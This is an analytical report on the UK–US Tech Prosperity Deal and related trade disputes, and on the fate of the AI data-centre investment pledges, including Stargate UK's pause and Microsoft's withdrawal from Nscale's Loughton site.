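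In late October Kirkwood described the revival of the Tech Prosperity Deal as partial, with the Digital Services Tax and online safety still unsettled. Another dispute began in early December, when ministers were considering whether to make viewers of streaming services such as Netflix pay the licence fee that funds the BBC. The US State Department said it was "concerned" and opposed measures that discriminate against American companies. On 4 December, Sarkar (2026) noted in *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions. Uncle Sam’s After Revenge* that Britain had so far escaped punishment for the Digital Services Tax.

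### The defence AI partnership

Despite the dispute, the two governments announced a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems for defence in September 2026. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on systems that both countries' forces can use together, including at sea and in the air, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

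This partnership overlaps with the Tech Prosperity Deal on protecting critical national infrastructure. Otherwise it seems separate, since defence bodies run it and none of the deal's eight AI items is a military project. The partnership suggests that the American government was willing to keep trade disputes apart from cooperation it valued for its own security.

### Pressure on British regulation

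Critics suspected from the start that Britain would weaken regulation in exchange for the deal. "We don't know what we have given away," Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now told Common Dreams when it was signed. Dearden feared for the digital tax and the rules on technology mergers, but the published text contains no concession on either. A year later, Kirkwood argued more specifically that because the United States can withhold the deal, each round of talks tempts ministers to give up regulatory powers for closer ties, and that it is doubtful what Britain would gain in return.

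Ministers have answered that they will not trade away tax or digital regulation. Some business groups argue instead that the rules are bad policy and Britain should drop them. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, calls the Digital Services Tax "an aberration in the tax code" that countries such as Canada and India have abandoned, and says action on it is probably the first condition for any serious digital agreement. This supports the critics on one point, since the industry also expects Britain to give up the tax in return for an agreement. Exporters have a separate reason to want a settlement, as business groups warned in June that a trade dispute over technology companies could cost manufacturers billions, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*.

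The deal gives the United States little leverage over Britain. When the United States suspended it, Britain lost meetings and unfunded research plans. The £31 billion of company pledges announced alongside the deal are not in its text and do not legally depend on it. Britain is unlikely to give up the £800 million a year it raises from the digital services tax to recover those meetings and plans. It has kept both the tax and the Online Safety Act through a year of suspension and partial talks.

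Tariffs are a much stronger means of pressure, and the US can use them without a memorandum. The government softened its language on the tax in August, straight after the warning about a 100 per cent tariff and eight months after the suspension. American pressure had also worked before the Tech Prosperity Deal existed. In July 2025 the Centre for European Reform (2025) wrote that London appeared to have made concessions on many of Trump's technology demands to secure its trade deal, partly by publicising its decisions not to follow EU approaches.

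That judgement seems to conflict with the complaint from Americans for Tax Reform that Britain had conceded nothing. Both can be right if Britain keeps its existing rules but becomes more cautious about making new ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*, reports a claim that would fit this pattern, that Burnham later dropped plans for a so-called warehouse tax over fears of a trade war with Trump. The motive is hard to verify, but abandoning a plan is politically much easier than repealing a law. The phrase "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" could matter most here, because Britain has yet to write its main rules on advanced AI.

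The two governments are also negotiating a digital trade agreement, separate from the Tech Prosperity Deal, which would be more serious because it would be binding. *The Price of the Deal*, an October 2026 report by the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, examines this agreement. *UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation at risk*, a summary by the Australian campaign network AFTINET, sets out the main concern. Recent American trade agreements protect companies' source code and algorithms from disclosure. Similar terms in a British agreement could make it harder to require safety tests or independent audits of AI models, and harder for Ofcom to get the information it needs to enforce the Online Safety Act. Companies could also challenge the Digital Services Tax under a general ban on discrimination, even if the agreement never mentioned the tax.

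These warnings concern terms that the two governments have not published, and Britain could refuse those terms or negotiate exceptions. If ministers accepted them, a later government could not ignore them the way it can ignore the Tech Prosperity Deal.

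## The investment pledges and what was built

The £31 billion of company pledges remained in place after the Tech Prosperity Deal was suspended. In its press release of 16 September 2025, the UK government gave figures for seven companies that add up to about £31.4 billion, with Microsoft accounting for 70 per cent.

| Company | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion ($30 billion) | 2025–2028 | AI infrastructure and continuing operations |
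| Google | £5 billion | Two years | Capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Not given | Data centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion ($2 billion) | To 2030 | Its UK business, including new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Not given | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Not given | Data centres for businesses |
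| Scale AI | £39 million | Two years | A larger London headquarters and more staff |

CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and Salesforce sells business software. AI Pathfinder is British, although ministers credited the whole £31 billion to American companies.

The government gave no investment figure for OpenAI, Nvidia or Nscale, the British company that was to supply the computing capacity for both Stargate UK and the Loughton supercomputer. Nvidia's main pledge was to work with other companies to deploy 120,000 GPUs across Britain, its largest rollout in Europe. It also promised to invest in British start-ups.

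Much of the £31 billion was not meant for construction. According to Ingham, Microsoft said that $15 billion of its $30 billion was capital spending, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The other half appears to be the cost of running its British business, which already employed 6,000 people. Google's £5 billion also includes research at DeepMind. Both companies would probably have spent some of this money without a government agreement. Excluding Microsoft's running costs alone reduces the total to about £20 billion.

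### How one data centre can count twice

The announced GPU numbers overlap. Nvidia's 120,000 GPUs include up to 60,000 that Nscale would install, and those seem to include up to 31,000 for Stargate UK and about 23,000 for Microsoft at Loughton. Adding up the four announcements would give 234,000 GPUs, almost twice what Nvidia planned.

Pledged money can overlap in the same way. In January 2025 Nscale pledged $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) for data centres in Britain. Ingham describes the £2 billion as Nscale's pledge to build and open its Loughton site. In September Microsoft earmarked part of its own $30 billion for the supercomputer at Loughton, where it had agreed to lease capacity from Nscale.

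Suppose a developer borrows £2 billion to build and equip a data centre, and a technology company agrees to pay £2.5 billion in rent over several years. The developer repays its lenders out of the rent. The two companies can truthfully announce £4.5 billion between them, but the country has gained one data centre that cost £2 billion.

This overlap probably does not inflate the £31 billion, since the government put no figure on Nscale's part in it, but double counting could arise when ministers add new pledges to old ones. They said the September commitments would "build on" £44 billion of earlier investment in AI and technology. If Nscale's January pledge was part of that £44 billion, a total of £75 billion would include both the cost of building Loughton and the rent for using it.

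In other cases officials counted carefully. CoreWeave cited a running total of £2.5 billion and Salesforce one of $6 billion, but officials included only the new money from each. They also seem to have left out Amazon's £8 billion, Oracle's $5 billion and the £10 billion that the investment firm Blackstone projected for a data centre campus in Northumberland. Including any of these would have taken the total well above £31 billion.

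### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025. They expected to spread it over several sites, including Cobalt Park near Newcastle, which is in the new North East AI Growth Zone. Nvidia would provide the chips, Nscale would expand its British capacity to house them, and OpenAI would be the customer.

OpenAI promised very little. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it wrote that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, "with the potential to scale to 31,000 GPUs over time". Offtake means renting capacity that someone else builds. The UK government used firmer language on the same day, writing that Nscale would partner with OpenAI "to deliver" the project.

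OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. Nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction at Cobalt Park, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. An AFP report published by BNN Bloomberg later described the pause as a withdrawal, though OpenAI's statement leaves room for a return.

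On 3 July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. OpenAI was to be a tenant, so it could reasonably leave the choice of land to Nscale. But the first chips were due within about six months of the announcement, and if OpenAI was counting on them, it would probably have wanted to know whether the site had a building and a power supply.

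When OpenAI halted Stargate UK, Britain lost the prospect of 8,000 GPUs, and perhaps 31,000 later. The TechRadar headline *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* exaggerates the loss by attributing the whole September total to the project. The government's list gave no sum for OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI blamed energy costs first. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web. Such differences affect data centres more than most businesses because data centres run day and night. One that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so every extra 10p per kilowatt-hour adds about £88 million to its annual bill.

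The price gap is large enough to deter any developer, but British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025. The price alone therefore cannot explain why the company changed its mind seven months later.

The regulatory explanation is weaker. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had cited unresolved questions about AI and copyright. TechRadar found no specifics in the company's statement and suggested copyright only as a possibility, because the government had recently reversed its position after protests from artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa. The copyright dispute is mainly about whether developers may train models on protected work without permission, whereas OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its models for British customers. Stricter training rules would have had little effect on that unless Britain also applied them to models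 trained abroad.

OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans. It failed to conclude a deal for capacity in Norway too, where electricity is cheap and British copyright law does not apply, which suggests that it had become more cautious about renting capacity in general. This is only one case, and there may have been local reasons. Nscale's main Norwegian site is six months behind schedule, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). The most likely explanation is that OpenAI needed to economise and high power prices made Britain an easy place to start.

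### Loughton and Microsoft's exit

The Loughton project, on the north-eastern edge of London, was separate from Stargate UK and had a different customer. Press reports often treat the two as one project, and The Next Web and TechRadar both cite the state of the Loughton site as evidence against Stargate UK. The only real link between the projects is Nscale, which was a partner in both.

Nscale planned to open the data centre by the end of 2026 and have 23,040 Nvidia GPUs running there for Microsoft by early 2027. Keir Starmer called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre". Ingham reported that the company still expected to open it in 2026 when Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, joined its board in March. By July it was clear that the grid could not connect the site in time, and the authorities have since told Nscale not to expect power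 before the 2030s.

On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. According to Dina, Microsoft gave no reason. When it confirmed the decision the next day, it said only that this "relates to a single site". The grid delay is the obvious explanation, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and a customer that wanted this generation of GPUs in 2027 would have no use for them in the 2030s.

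Microsoft does not seem to have lost confidence in Nscale itself. The two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion that run until 2033. A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of that business.

Nscale replied that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power and other British sites. It blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected. Even if it finds the power, it will need a new tenant. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 per cent of its contracts, Dina noted, and Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. It was preparing to raise up to $3 billion on the New York stock market, but investors are unlikely to want that money spent on a £2 billion building with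 no customer.

The wider problem is the very long queue to connect to the grid. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity that network companies had contracted to supply to new users rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, according to figures from the energy regulator Ofgem cited by Ingham. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts, more than 13 times the AI-capable capacity that ministers expected the country to need by 2030. Most of those projects cannot be serious, but they hold places in the queue that a viable project might need.

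In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging large data centre projects a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection. A 100-megawatt project would pay roughly £24 million to £71 million. It would get the money back once it was connected and lose it if it left the queue early. The fee should discourage speculators, but parts of London may still need new cables and substations.

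### The "phantom investments" inquiry

In March 2026, before either project had visibly failed, the Guardian published an investigation into the AI investments ministers had been announcing. Its reporter, Aisha Down, went to Loughton and found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Nscale had said in September 2025 that it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying the site, but the newspaper found that land records still listed another company as the owner. Registration can lag well behind a sale, so the records do not prove that Nscale's statement was false. The scaffolding yard is stronger evidence that the project was behind schedule, because Nscale was due to open a data centre there nine months later.

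The Guardian then compared the government's announcements with the paperwork behind them. According to The Next Web, ministers had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The government had presented a pledge as a contract, which is a more serious error than an optimistic forecast. The £14 billion figure for private commitments that accompanied the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 also came from the companies' own statements.

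Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) summarised the newspaper's wider case that some of the facilities might not be new investments and that nobody could account for the promised jobs. The trade magazine asked in its headline whether the pledges were "empty promises or slow growth". Slow growth is a reasonable defence of many of them, because developers need years to obtain land, planning permission, power and chips. Microsoft gave itself until 2028, and it is normal for the site of a project due in 2030 to be an empty field six months after the announcement.

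That defence works only if someone checks the projects as their dates approach, but DSIT told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The department could have followed the companies' progress with little effort. Planning applications and land ownership are on public record, and a reporter found the problem at Loughton by visiting.

Ministers also had chances to ask the companies directly. Within five weeks of the announcements, Liz Kendall held an introductory meeting with Microsoft about British technology on 6 October 2025 and met CoreWeave about AI infrastructure on 21 October (DSIT, 2026). DSIT's register of ministers' meetings has only a one-line entry for each, so it is unclear whether she asked when building would start.

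The government continued to announce investment totals. At London Tech Week in June 2026, two months after OpenAI's pause, it promoted new pledges from the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

### What is going ahead

Google has the clearest result. In September 2025 it opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire, and the UK government announced the opening as part of the company's £5 billion pledge. The data centre must have been under construction long before the Tech Prosperity Deal, so the deal did not cause the investment.

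Nscale, BT and Nvidia are also going ahead with a smaller project, which will provide up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three sites. BT already owns the sites, so the project avoids the long search for land. Fourteen megawatts is about 0.2 per cent of the 6 gigawatts that ministers want by 2030.

Most of Microsoft's pledge still stands, and the company has two more years to spend it. But the Loughton supercomputer was the only specific project the government named when it announced the $30 billion, so outsiders now have little to check the rest against. Stargate UK and Loughton together could have taken about 54,000 of the 120,000 GPUs in Nvidia's target, or 45 per cent. Nscale could still install those chips for other customers, and it is unclear how many of the remaining 66,000 are in place.

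By coincidence, Nscale is also to supply 66,000 newer Nvidia GPUs to a Microsoft data centre campus in Sines, Portugal, where it has invested €695 million. The Next Web presents Portugal as where the money went instead. Nscale might have built there anyway, but the comparison suggests that the company could find chips and a customer, and that its problem in Britain was power.

### Jobs and "sovereign" computing

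Data centres are expensive and employ few people once they are open. Nscale expected the £2 billion Loughton data centre to create 250 permanent jobs, or one for every £8 million spent. Ministers had said the September package would bring tens of thousands of skilled jobs.

In January 2026 CoreWeave and its partners announced a data centre at Airdrie, Scotland, with £8.2 billion of investment and 3,800 jobs. Common Weal, a Scottish think tank, doubted both figures, although it considered CoreWeave a credible company. At Loughton's ratio of jobs to investment, £8.2 billion would support about 1,000 permanent jobs. The 3,800 figure may include construction jobs and jobs at other businesses, which are real but often temporary or hard to attribute to the project. Google's estimate of 8,250 jobs a year also covers jobs "at UK businesses" in general, few of which can be in its data centre.

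OpenAI and the government both described the planned capacity as sovereign. OpenAI argued that some customers, such as public services, banks and national security bodies, need AI that runs on computers in Britain. This is a benefit because a hospital or a bank may be unable to send sensitive records abroad, and a data centre in Britain is subject to British courts and regulators.

Location gives a government much less control over whether the capacity exists. Nscale is British, but each of its two large projects depended on American chips and a single American customer. OpenAI paused one project for commercial reasons and Microsoft left the other, and ministers could not stop either company. The BT project is better described as sovereign, since two British companies will run it on BT's existing sites, although its chips still come from Nvidia.
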